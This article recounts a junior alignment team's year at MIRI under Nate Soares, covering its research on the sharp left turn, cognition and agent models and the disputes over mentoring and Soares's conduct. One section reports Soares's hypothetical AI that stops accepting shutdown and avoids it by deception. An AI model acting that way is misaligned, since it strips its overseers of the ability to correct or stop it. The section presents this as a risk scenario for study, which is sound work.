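# Thomas Kwa's year of research at MIRI under Nate Soares, and the 2023 dialogue about it

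## How the project was set up in 2022

From September 2022 to September 2023, a small team of junior researchers worked on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk from AI smarter than humans. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Vivek Hebbar led the team, and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, mentored it intermittently. The team began with an idea of Soares's called the sharp left turn, then moved to general questions about how goal-directed thinking works. Its members said it produced little research.

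Most of the public record of that year is a single written conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. It was published on 2 October 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, and its entries run from 6 to 27 September. Kwa was one of the team's first members. Bird Concept and Raemon are the screen names of two LessWrong moderators, who asked him questions. Kwa was the only team member to take part in the first half, after which three colleagues joined. Jeremy Gillen wrote at length and objected to Kwa's gloomy tone, Peter Barnett took a position between theirs, and Hebbar left a short note. The other two members, James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen, did not take part.

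The other participants wrote the dialogue without Soares, sent it to him afterwards and added his reply at the end. He warned that he had only skimmed the text. So Kwa, Gillen and Barnett give their recollections at some length, while Soares, their mentor, has only a few paragraphs. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa said he had wanted to start a discussion of research questions, such as how secrecy slows research down and how newcomers can stop flailing. He had been meaning to write something since the project ended, and doubted he would have managed it without the hours the two moderators put in.

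### MIRI before the project

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. He later decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment.

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. It was on agent foundations, which is theoretical research into what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant to hold for any capable agent. A typical problem is that a real AI would be part of the world it reasons about. It would be smaller than that world and would have to reason about itself, whereas the textbook model places an agent outside its environment, exchanging well-defined inputs and outputs with it. MIRI's researchers call the real AI's situation embedded agency and have tried to describe it mathematically.

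It is not obvious how such work makes any actual AI safer. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, answered that the solutions were meant for what he called deconfusion, not as building instructions. Deconfusion means getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he was no longer confused, though he was not a better mathematician than they were, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

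MIRI's main example of deconfusion was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Working engineers had no use for it, but Soares was pleased because MIRI could not have written down any theory of the kind a few years earlier. He admitted that such progress is hard to demonstrate, because for the time being the case that a result had cleared something up rested mostly on abstract argument, with few working demonstrations. A junior team that took up deconfusion would have the same trouble telling whether it was making progress.

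The 2018 update also announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private unless it specifically decided to release something. One reason was that writing for outsiders takes time. MIRI also feared that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares did not know whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound on every number in a calculation, makes computation safer but not faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory cannot classify pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it heavily to invent the machine learning that can. Soares also reported that researchers avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and thought more freely in private. He expected the policy to have substantial downsides, including the loss of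 outside feedback and of chances to try out new collaborators.

Much of this private work belonged to a programme that MIRI had started in 2017 to find an alternative to gradient descent (the method of training neural networks by many small corrections). The aim was a new basis for AI that people could understand and steer from the start. Soares gave the programme up in 2020, writing in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow for the deadline they believed the field faced. He was no more hopeful about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, and described MIRI as regrouping.

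Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans, supported its remaining research on a smaller scale and wrote about why it thought the situation was bad. The idea of the sharp left turn comes from this period.

### The sharp left turn

In mid-2022, Soares predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over to situations far outside its training, but its alignment will not. He illustrated this with a fictional company, OpenMind, whose engineers train an AI in a great many video games and simulations. Some characters in the games act as operators, and the engineers train the AI to let these characters remove it from play, so that it will accept being switched off. The training works, and the engineers also find that the AI answers moral questions as well as any other kind. They conclude that alignment was easy.

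Then the system becomes general enough to master subjects it never trained on. It keeps what it learned about thinking accurately, such as not persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, if the engineers trained it out of that. But it is no longer willing to be switched off, and it starts avoiding shutdown, using deception when that helps.

Soares argued that a system would keep the reasoning skills it learned in training but lose the trained habit of letting people turn it off. In his view, accurate reasoning has a simple common structure, as arithmetic does, so many kinds of training tasks teach the same skills. Those skills serve any goal equally well, and nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goals its makers intended. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to keep running, which works against the habit of letting people turn it off.

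His precedent was human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, which they did by following hunger and desire, without any notion of genes. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they did not adopt passing on their genes as their aim, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

A commenter under the post asked how much this one case could prove. Any alignment method that works will exploit some difference between training an AI and evolving a human, so the analogy alone cannot separate good proposals from bad ones. The same commenter asked why skill at science should arrive together with the coherent pursuit of goals, when a system might acquire the first long before the second. Soares had granted in the post that engineers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust, and had left the detailed argument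 for elsewhere. He also thought most of the early evidence was already in, so people who doubted him now would probably go on doubting until it was too late, and he acknowledged that this was an awkward feature of his view. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, includes the case for the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will be supervising the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

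Soares said he hoped newcomers to the field would attack the problem head-on. On 12 July 2022 he published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), which went through a range of current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem. Hebbar's team started work two months later.

After a year on the subject, Kwa no longer thought of the sharp left turn as a well-defined failure mode. In the dialogue he broke it into an observation and a prediction. He observed that capabilities will sometimes generalise farther than alignment under some conditions, such as feedback inside the system or an overseer that enforces alignment only shallowly. He predicted that practical designs for very capable AI will probably meet those conditions. He added that the problem gets harder if general ability, dangerous ability and whatever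 breaks the safety measures all appear at once. A fast jump in capabilities would make this worse but is not required.

Soares had explanations for why the turn should happen. Kwa was not sure he believed them, and he had never heard some of them because Soares kept them confidential. The original post had once seemed vague to Kwa but now read naturally, though he put the chance that it was basically true below 80%. If Kwa is right about what the term covers, the team had set out to characterise something that has no single mechanism, without access to some of the arguments for it.

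### The team

Kwa names Hebbar, Barnett and himself as the initial team. Kwa worked full time from September 2022 to March 2023 and quarter time after that. MIRI's staff page *Peter Barnett* lists his starting date as December 2022, so the team may have been smaller in its first months, or Barnett may have worked with it before formally joining.

Lucassen and Larsen arrived around January 2023 through SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established mentors. Its autumn 2022 announcement, *SERI MATS Program*, offered six weeks of part-time online study followed by two months in person, and listed Soares and Hebbar as mentors. Larsen had first gone through the programme in summer 2022 under the researcher John Wentworth. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he returned for the winter round with Soares and continued the work at MIRI. Gillen joined last, in May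 2023, after a project with Larsen on similar topics. His account of the year is the warmest of the four and covers only the final months.

By Kwa's count, nobody on the team except Barnett had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only the experience they gained at SERI MATS. Barnett had a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago and had published on quantum optics and quantum fluids. He had also been in the first MATS cohort and had worked on reward learning, the problem of inferring people's preferences from their behavior, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

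Hebbar's 2022 posts, listed on his LessWrong profile, *Vivek Hebbar*, are about the mathematics of neural networks. Several deal with how much a trained network's internal settings can vary while it performs equally well. Another, from the month the project began, is about how much the result of training depends on the path it took. Kwa had been writing about the theory of rational choice, according to his profile, *Thomas Kwa*. In September 2022 he also posted a critique of an alignment plan based on shard theory, the view that training gives an AI a collection of drives tied to particular contexts instead of one overall goal. Both men had shown they could find a question and write up an answer, but neither had a record in the kind of work Soares did.

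### What Kwa hoped for, and what Soares had agreed to

Kwa joined because Hebbar impressed him. He had good early conversations with him and wanted to speed up whatever Hebbar was doing. He also described the decision as a bet on an unlikely but very large payoff from Hebbar's collaboration with Soares, and in the dialogue he listed four forms the payoff might have taken:

- Everyone studying cognition, in alignment and in mainstream AI alike, might be going about it badly. A team that did it properly could then build an aligned AI of human-level generality, or get more than a fifth of the way there.
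- Soares might understand dangers that the rest of the field was neglecting, the sharp left turn among them. It turned out that the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, was already thinking about these.
- The team might publish a clear summary of Soares's views. Kwa thought Soares communicated badly, and pointed to a series of published debates between MIRI and other researchers that had left many disagreements where they were.
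- Working with Soares might make the team much better at alignment research.

The last of these came closest to happening. Kwa felt he understood the problem far better than he had a year before, but he could not tell how much of that to credit to Soares, since the whole field had more concrete research directions by then. The moderators asked whether the team would have done better on its own. Kwa said that, given what they knew at the start, it definitely would not have. He said the entire point was to learn how Soares thought and bet on it, and without that nothing would have distinguished them from any other group of junior researchers.

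In his reply, Soares described the arrangement as a reluctant favour. By his account, Hebbar had shown him some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn and asked for his opinion. Soares did not find the arguments convincing, but they were more concrete than most of what he saw. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some of his friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own attention. They compromised on occasional mentoring, in practice about one week in six, which pleased neither of them. Soares called the arrangement a "sad/grudging shot", and thought that without this background many of the year's shortcomings would look like unforced errors. He also objected to any suggestion that his hopes had driven the project.

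Soares said he was working from memory, a year later, but Kwa's account fits his. Kwa called the reply important context and recalled Soares warning at the outset that he would have little time for mentoring. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Soares added that his agreement about confidential information had likewise been with Hebbar, whose judgement the others were to follow, and that the others may never have understood this. Kwa had understood that the group could not share Soares's ideas with outsiders without Soares's own approval.

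## What the team worked on, September 2022 to September 2023

### From the sharp left turn to cognition

Like Soares in his July 2022 post, the team began by asking how existing alignment proposals would fail, usually because of the sharp left turn. It also asked how to get around these failures. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Barnett recalls that the team might eventually have written an equivalent of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that introduced much of the field's vocabulary for trained systems that develop their own goals.

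Hebbar's application questions give a fair idea of this kind of work. He wrote them for people who wanted to join him and Soares through SERI MATS, and the October 2022 forum post *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces them. In one exercise, the applicant picks an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, such as guarding a diamond in a room against robbers and drones. The applicant describes the training process as concretely as possible, then takes two or three arguments from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. For each one, the applicant works out whether it is valid here, what exactly would go wrong and what loopholes it leaves. Finally, the applicant suggests a fix for one of the problems and judges whether more tinkering could lead to a solution or whether some obstacle rules out every proposal of that type.

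Another exercise asks applicants to design an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe, using a computer with unlimited speed and memory. This goal avoids the need to define human values. Hebbar asked for detailed pseudocode because verbal descriptions often hide how hard a component is to specify. The problem is still very hard because someone has to define diamond in whatever terms the machine uses to describe the world, and more computing power does not do that.

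Barnett thought the early work had some success but was not exceptional, because the team did not yet understand the sharp left turn or Soares's picture of it. They never wrote their equivalent of the 2019 paper. Kwa said they had thought a little about when capabilities generalise farther than alignment but had come up with nothing groundbreaking.

Next they tried to learn how Soares saw the problem, which pushed them towards studying cognition. As Barnett understood him, Soares believes that you have to understand how a mind works to see how an alignment plan will fail, and that this is close to the only way to build a safe AI of human-level generality. (Barnett called this the view of a "Straw-Nate", to flag that he might be simplifying.) Kwa described their eventual subject as idealised consequentialist cognition. Consequentialist cognition is thinking that picks actions by their expected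 effects on the world, and the team hoped for basic insights into its ideal forms.

Barnett reports that later in the project, Soares seemed to think the goal had always been to understand cognition. Barnett remembered it differently, and thought the team would have chosen better early problems if someone had told them this. He guessed that Soares had either wanted to test their research taste by letting them find good directions themselves, or believed that telling people what to do works badly. Soares did not respond to this point. His own account of Hebbar's first approach, with ideas about the sharp left turn, fits Barnett's memory of where the project started, as does Kwa's account.

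For most of the year, the team repeatedly took up a problem or an approach to one, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. Around March 2023, Kwa concluded that the project was not producing enough concrete problems and cut his time on it to a quarter. Gillen arrived in May. Barnett saw something of a step change around June, when the team understood what Soares wanted from them and began learning more of his specific research methods, though by then he thought it was "too little, too late".

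Two colleagues also remember the summer as productive. Around the end of June, Hebbar started a new research direction that he said he would not have found without Soares's mentoring, and he was still working on it in September. Gillen said that in the last few months Soares would look at their research, point out where it was going wrong and explain how to spot similar mistakes. He found this extremely valuable, but could not compare it with the earlier months because he had not been there.

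### Two intuitions in tension

Kwa gives the fullest public description of the research method Soares was teaching. You start with an intuition that something is possible and another that it is impossible. Then you work through concrete cases and try to prove theorems until you see which intuition is wrong, or what assumption each rests on. In practice you alternate between finding tensions and examining them with philosophy, mathematics and computer science, until the problem is clear enough to form a theory and some testable hypotheses.

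Kwa thought that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, might have developed this way, though he was unsure of the history. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking just the closed one. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your action causes, therefore recommends taking both. But people who follow this advice predictably leave with a thousand dollars, and a rational agent should not predictably lose. Kwa suggested that researchers resolved this conflict by deciding that doing well by your own expectations matters more than following principles that sound rational.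 In his account, they then had to generate more test cases and look for subtle problems.

The team used free will as a practice problem. Suppose Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work, feeling able to swerve off it but not doing so. If the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have swerved. Kwa thought this was a confusion about the word "could" and nothing to get excited about.

Kwa explained the difficulty further in a comment under the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues. You can define one "could" to mean that Asher feels able to drive off the cliff, and another to mean that Asher will drive off it if you run the deterministic universe forward. Asher could drive off in the first sense but not in the second. Kwa argued that if you stop there, or pick one definition and declare one side the winner, you have settled an argument about words, like whether a taco is a sandwich,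 and lost both intuitions before learning anything from them. He thought there was some state of mind in which you keep both intuitions long enough to lay out the assumptions behind each. From there you might reach Yudkowsky's position on free will, and then invent a new decision theory. The hardest part for Kwa was having the intuitions in the first place.

Yudkowsky had set out much of that position in 2008, in *Possibility and Could-ness*. He describes a simple planning program that has to work out which states its available actions would lead to, label all of those states reachable, and pick the action whose result it ranks highest. Even if the program is deterministic, it has to consider actions it will not take, because its choice is not computed until it finishes. Yudkowsky argues that the feeling of "I could" is what this label is like from the inside. On this view, Asher could drive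 off the cliff if Asher wanted to, even if it is physically impossible that Asher will ever want to.

This answer is more useful than a pair of definitions because it describes a choice as the output of a calculation, which lets you ask what else in the world depends on the same calculation. Functional decision theory, which MIRI developed, is built on that question. Its main practical difference from standard game theory is in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Under standard game theory, a player should betray when the game is played once. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says that two agents that follow functional decision theory cooperate, but also that nobody yet knew how to handle dependencies on a shared calculation in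 general. Kwa did not endorse this family of theories over its rivals either, partly because nobody had fully formalised it.

Some commenters were less impressed by the exercise. One said it needed a third sense of "could", for what Asher would be able to do counterfactually. Another pointed out that nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether the universe is deterministic, so it is also consistent to answer that Asher could have swerved because the universe isn't deterministic. The same commenter added that becoming less confused may mean finding several right answers or none.

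Kwa offered a pair of intuitions about rockets that felt more alive to him. Rocket engines are more efficient when the exhaust is faster, and light molecules move faster than heavy ones with the same energy. This seems to explain why hydrogen-oxygen engines work best with more hydrogen than they can burn. But the spare hydrogen adds no energy, so the same energy is shared among more molecules. A commenter calculated that going from eight parts oxygen per part hydrogen, by mass, to four reduces the theoretical energy by only about 10%. The eight-to-one mixture also burns hotter, which wastes energy by breaking up some of the water it has just made. The commenter thought this breakup was the main cause, while another reader put more weight on the lightness of the exhaust. The method worked quickly here, in a field with known equations and engines to check against.

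Kwa said he never learned to produce such pairs and did not know how Soares did it. The intuitions his teammates shared seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable. He felt much more competent at examining a tension once he had one. He thought this was basically ordinary research, made harder in agent foundations because there are few examples of the systems being studied.

### The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

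Kwa had some outside support for the method. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, told him that people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had done something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, a form of the reward learning Barnett had worked on there. The tension in that case was between theorems that you cannot infer someone's goals from behaviour and the everyday fact that you can get a good idea of people's preferences by watching them.

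The theorems are fairly strong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that different goals can make exactly the same behaviour optimal, in which case no amount of watching optimal behaviour will tell them apart. The problem is worse if the agent makes mistakes. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that watching the agent in many more tasks may not help, and that you have to assume something about how the agent plans. This largely resolves the tension, since people who read each other's preferences successfully do make such assumptions.

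Kwa thought inverse reinforcement learning "didn't go anywhere" in the end, but that CHAI's work on it still supported the basic idea of the method. The CHAI researchers left the confused stage fairly quickly and went on to computer science theory and experiments. "At MIRI we never got there," he said. He did not know the details, but guessed that CHAI's problem was simpler.

### Metacognition and shifting ontologies

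Kwa named two recurring difficulties when he listed what the year had taught him about alignment. He thought they had caused a number of the team's proposals to fail, though he had not been closely involved in this part of the work.

One problem was making sure that a system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, kept the meaning its makers intended. MIRI had long known of this problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written by one of its researchers when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can make plans. Suppose that Hebbar's diamond maximiser defines diamond in terms of carbon atoms, then discovers a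 physics in which atoms are not basic objects. Something has to determine which arrangements in the new theory count as the old carbon. If a proposal fixes the goal at the start but doesn't specify how to do this, the result is left to chance.

The other difficulty was metacognition, or reflection, which Kwa defined as reasoning that uses a model of yourself, or applying your planning process to your own planning. He expected any superintelligence to do this, and probably early human-level systems too. An AI that reflects might rewrite its concepts in a more efficient language, which would cause de Blanc's problem. It might invent a branch of moral philosophy that changes its priorities, or parts of it with their own aims might take it over. Forbidding reflection might make an AI much worse at science. Kwa thought the Apollo programme would probably have failed if its scientists had been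 unable to examine and improve how they did research.

Early on, the team tried to make a big list of such failures. They gradually moved to building small models of the systems in question to see how the failures arise. The number of items on the list worried Kwa less than the lack of any known mathematical structure behind metacognition, without which nobody can engineer it to be safe. He thought the whole problem could not be solved yet. A commenter who wanted to see the list anyway noted that Kwa's definition was broad, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, arguably already met it when run as an agent.

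### Gillen's Bayes net agent

In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Gillen described in detail one example of the model-building, which he called fairly typical. He wanted the simplest possible agent that could learn more accurate beliefs about the world without changing what its goal means.

He started with an agent whose model of the world is a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as whether it rained or whether the grass is wet, and arrows show which variables depend directly on which. Each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Researchers often picture an agent's beliefs this way. For example, *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* treats the world model as one big causal diagram.

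The appeal of Bayes nets is clearest in comparison with Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of learning in which the hypotheses are all the computer programs that might have produced the agent's observations. These programs are completely separate, so a goal defined using the part of one program that corresponds to diamonds, if it has one, means nothing in another. In a Bayes net, different models can share variables. The agent can therefore replace a crude account of how diamonds form with a detailed one and keep the variable for the amount of diamond, which its goal refers to. Gillen added that this works only "kinda, sometimes".

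Then Barnett noticed that the agent could not plan to acquire evidence. Gillen does not explain why, but the likely reason is that the agent treated a plan as a fixed list of actions. Suppose a diamond is in box A or box B with equal probability, and the agent may open only one box but can look through a window first. As a fixed list, "look, then open A" succeeds half the time, the same as "open A", so the agent would see no value in looking. It would value looking only if it expected to choose a box based on what it saw.

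So the agent has to model its own future planning, a problem the team reached by trying to repair the agent. This is difficult because the later self will know more and will have thought for longer, so the present self cannot simply compute what it will decide. An agent also cannot hold a complete model of itself. MIRI had worked on both difficulties for years, through logical induction and through what it calls Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent smarter than yourself, whose exact choices you cannot predict. Gillen came away understanding and respecting both lines of research much more, because the team had unintentionally run into a reason for them.

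The team kept proposing patches, working through their consequences on paper and finding new faults. They fixed a few of these but left many unfixed. Most versions of the agent had a world model small enough to program, but the team treated it as a sketch to reason about. Gillen's bottleneck was making the model concrete. Potential problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he built a tiny, completely explicit version and tried to patch that.

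He was clear that the example produced no insights new to other people. The team independently arrived at problems MIRI already took seriously, which is some evidence that the method leads to real questions. But this method is also a slow way for MIRI's trainees to learn what MIRI had already worked on.

### Side projects

The team spent some of its time on symbolic AI, the older approach in which a program reasons with explicit rules and symbols. They studied SAT solvers, programs that search for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. They wrote one from scratch using the standard modern algorithm, conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it, adds a rule that forbids that combination and backs up. The team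 also read a few papers, but Kwa thought they could have looked at other areas, such as logic. He had the impression that most symbolic AI had failed, and after the project he still had no good idea why.

Frustrated, Kwa asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction, and together they came up with two other projects. One was to understand style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture in the manner of another. The other was to build a white-box system, one whose workings people can read, that solves Winograd schemas. These are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues)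 reports that language models had passed 90% on such problems by 2019, so the project would have been interesting for its readable method rather than its correct answers.

Kwa worked on both intermittently for a few months, made little progress, and went back to Soares for advice. He then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares had only meant that, although he did not see the relevance, the work might not be totally useless if Kwa was excited by it.

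### The dispute over concrete problems

Kwa's main complaint about the research was that it did not generate enough concrete problems to work on. Gillen found this odd. He said in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues that a large part of the skill they were trying to learn was turning vague conceptual confusions into concrete problems, and he thought they had succeeded quite a few times.

Kwa answered that the shortage bothered him for three reasons. If the goal was to get better at deconfusion, they had picked problems that were too hard, because people training a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time. The shortage was also a sign that they were not making progress fast enough, either because they were inexperienced or because there was nothing to find, and it made the work less fun. Raemon, one of the moderators, thought the point about difficulty was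 central and wanted someone to design a curriculum for practising the deconfusion step.

Gillen had already conceded that the team spent the vast majority of its time on things other than solving concrete problems, and that most directions did not lead anywhere useful. He and Kwa disagreed more about the value of failed attempts. Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and one of his examples of success was his Bayes net agent, which still had unpatched faults. Kwa felt that the team learned very little from the directions it abandoned. A success rate well below half is tolerable if Gillen is right, but wastes most of a year if Kwa is. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Kwa had gone to quarter time before Gillen arrived and before the improvement that Barnett dates to June.

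Hebbar did not feel the lack either. His problem was far from formally defined, but it felt concrete enough to work on. He thought he was naturally more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems that depend on an intuitive sense of what the problem is about. He added that one person can have enough of this sense to make progress and still be unable to pass it on. That would explain why he was content with his direction while Kwa, on the same team, had nothing to work on.

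Soares recalled Kwa repeatedly asking how he could learn these abstract skills by studying the internals of a small language model. Soares answered "boy wouldn't that be nice". When Kwa proposed such a project, Soares said he did not see how it would work, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn from it. He explained that he was partly trying to teach Kwa how to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results. Kwa would try the project and report that it felt fake. Soares said that if he saw a way to solve alignment through small experiments, he would be doing them himself, so he was not withholding concrete problems from Kwa. Kwa had wished to be "spoon-fed concrete computer science problems", though he admitted that this was not very compatible with a project whose goal was deconfusion.

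## Mentoring, communication and secrecy: why the work stalled

Kwa thought the project severely lacked feedback loops, in which a researcher tries something, learns whether it worked and adjusts. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, he attributed this to a shortage of concrete problems and an unclear theory of change, meaning the team had no clear account of how its research would make AI safer. He thought the problem was probably a combination of the team's inexperience, Soares's somewhat eccentric method and the difficulty of communicating with him. He also thought the team had been too secretive. His colleagues agreed with parts of this, but Gillen thought Soares had mentored well and the secrecy was reasonable.

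### One week in six

In a mentoring week, the team talked to Soares for about four hours a day. They then worked without him for about five weeks, with a text channel that was less useful. Assuming a five-day mentoring week, this comes to about twenty hours every six weeks, or more than three hours a week on average. A participant in the later discussion put the year's total at over 200 hours. Soares therefore gave the team a fair amount of time, but someone who started in a wrong direction just after a mentoring week could continue for more than a month before he saw it.

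Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares told him this would be more of a burden. Kwa did not record why, but the likely reason is that weekly meetings would have interrupted Soares's own work all year, and he had agreed to mentor only reluctantly.

Barnett said the team often lost several months to work that Soares did not find promising, and he thought they could have avoided this. The gaps between sessions cannot fully explain this, since any two-month stretch would normally have included a mentoring week. Either the team did not show Soares what they were doing, or he did not make his opinion clear when they did. The second happened with Kwa's side projects, when Kwa mistook lukewarm permission for approval.

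### Talking with Soares

Kwa found Soares hard to talk to. Soares would state very non-obvious views about alignment as if they were obvious, without really explaining them. He thought in a different ontology from everyone else and often relied on odd analogies. He also changed almost nothing about his behaviour for social reasons.

One of the analogies was about chess. Some of the team's early proposals involved training an AI to have a property that would help with alignment, and Soares saw that the AI might not learn the property well. He told Kwa that even if Kwa were trained to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, he still could not beat grandmasters. The point seems to be that training toward the right target does not guarantee reaching it. Kwa called the analogy unhelpful. It is easy to follow if you already know what is wrong with the proposal, but the team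 was relying on it to find out.

Kwa also said that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone did not understand or had a mistaken approach, and that this conditioned the team to express less disagreement. Kwa disagreed with many parts of Soares's worldview and guessed that Soares could have convinced him on about a third of them. But he was too afraid to bring them all up, and expected that Soares would stop talking to him out of despair if he did. This hurt a project meant to learn how Soares thought, because Kwa missed arguments that might have changed his mind and Soares did not hear the objections Kwa held back.

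Barnett gave a fuller account in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* (2023), a thread of comments that began under the dialogue. He said that a question could set off a rant from Soares that made the person feel dumb for asking. Soares often seemed to be answering a different question, or treating what someone had said as the dumbest version of it, and it was hard to get a word in to tell him so. Barnett admitted that the questions often turned out to be confused. This is expected in deconfusion work, where part of the job is finding out which questions are reasonable to ask. He complained that Soares could have given basically the same feedback without making people feel bad.

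Barnett also had some sympathy for Soares, who had not really signed up to be a mentor. The team kept requesting meetings, so Soares assumed they were all right with the difficulties. He was often fun and kind when they talked about anything other than alignment. Barnett credited Soares with most of what he himself had learned that year and said he would probably still join the project, though he was not convinced that the learning had to be so painful.

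Gillen estimated that communication problems slowed the project by a factor of about two. He still thought Soares did a good job given his goals. A twofold slowdown is large, but removing it would have given the team only the equivalent of a second year at the same pace. The problems may have been worse in the earlier months, which Gillen did not see.

Gillen and Hebbar gave the most favourable accounts of the mentoring, perhaps mostly because of their circumstances. Gillen arrived just before the June improvement, when Kwa was already on quarter time, and Hebbar had dealt with Soares directly from the start. Kwa remarked that the other two had met with Soares more than he had.

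Barnett's account is a partial test of this inference, because he was there both before and after June. He noticed the improvement, but he did not limit his complaints to the months before it, so timing is probably not the whole explanation. Temperament may also matter. Gillen called himself unusually compatible with Soares's style, and Hebbar was comfortable with open-ended problems. People who got on with Soares may also have sought more meetings with him. Four accounts are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since Lucassen and Larsen have not given theirs.

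### The dispute over Soares's conduct

Kwa's remarks prompted others to describe their own dealings with Soares, and these accounts soon dominated the comments. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher outside the team, said Soares was aggressive and mean in a 90-minute conversation they had in July 2022. Turner said the conversation killed his excitement for engaging with MIRI's circle and dampened his interest in alignment theory. KurtB, an office operations contractor at MIRI from September 2017 to June 2018, described angry outbursts by Soares over small matters such as groceries and a bicycle pump.

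Both of them mainly wanted Soares or MIRI to warn people in advance. Turner added that a fair share of the current and former MIRI employees he had talked to had basically fine interactions with Soares. In October 2024, KurtB amended his account to say, in fairness to Soares, that Turner might have contributed significantly to their clash, but KurtB kept his overall view.

Soares apologised to the contractor. He accepted the descriptions as accurate, though he thought they left out context, and said that his attempts to change had only partly succeeded. He attributed what had gone wrong with Turner to frustration, and what had gone wrong with Hebbar's team to despair. He said an onlooker would have seen him raise his voice and be mean to Turner, but with the team would have seen him sad and pained, talking quietly, struggling for words and not really expecting any of it to work.

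Soares did not recall getting frustrated with anyone on the team the way he had with Turner. This fits Kwa's description of his distress. Barnett's account fits less well, because he said Soares could "bulldoze" people in conversation, the same word Turner had used for his own experience.

Gillen disagreed with the critics. He said Soares had told people beforehand how he communicates and, by Gillen's somewhat idiosyncratic standards, was about as respectful as Kwa. Kwa agreed, with some caveats, including that he still found Soares difficult to work with after reading Soares's guide to communicating with him.

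However, not everyone had received a warning in time. Soares remembered taking Hebbar for a long walk and listing the ways working together might be unpleasant, though Hebbar only faintly remembered this. Soares did not warn the others because he thought of them as Hebbar's employees and expected Hebbar to do it. He later called it silly not to have checked. The team got the guide through someone who knew Soares, but only after its first in-person meetings with him in December 2022. By the time Gillen joined, his colleagues could tell him what to expect. Barnett doubted that a warning would have changed anyone's decision to join, but thought it would have helped them prepare.

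Jacob Steinhardt, who has managed many researchers but had little inside knowledge of MIRI, pointed out that an organisation's leaders are much less likely to get useful feedback if people are afraid to cross them. Another commenter objected that people can easily feel dismissed in a frank conversation about whether their work is making progress, even if what they hear is true and useful. That is a fair defence of blunt criticism, but Kwa's experience still supports Steinhardt's point, because Kwa kept quiet about disagreements he would otherwise have raised.

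On 7 October 2023, LessWrong's moderators moved the argument to its own thread, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. Kwa thought the argument was worth having somewhere but was sad that it had crowded out the research questions he wanted people to discuss.

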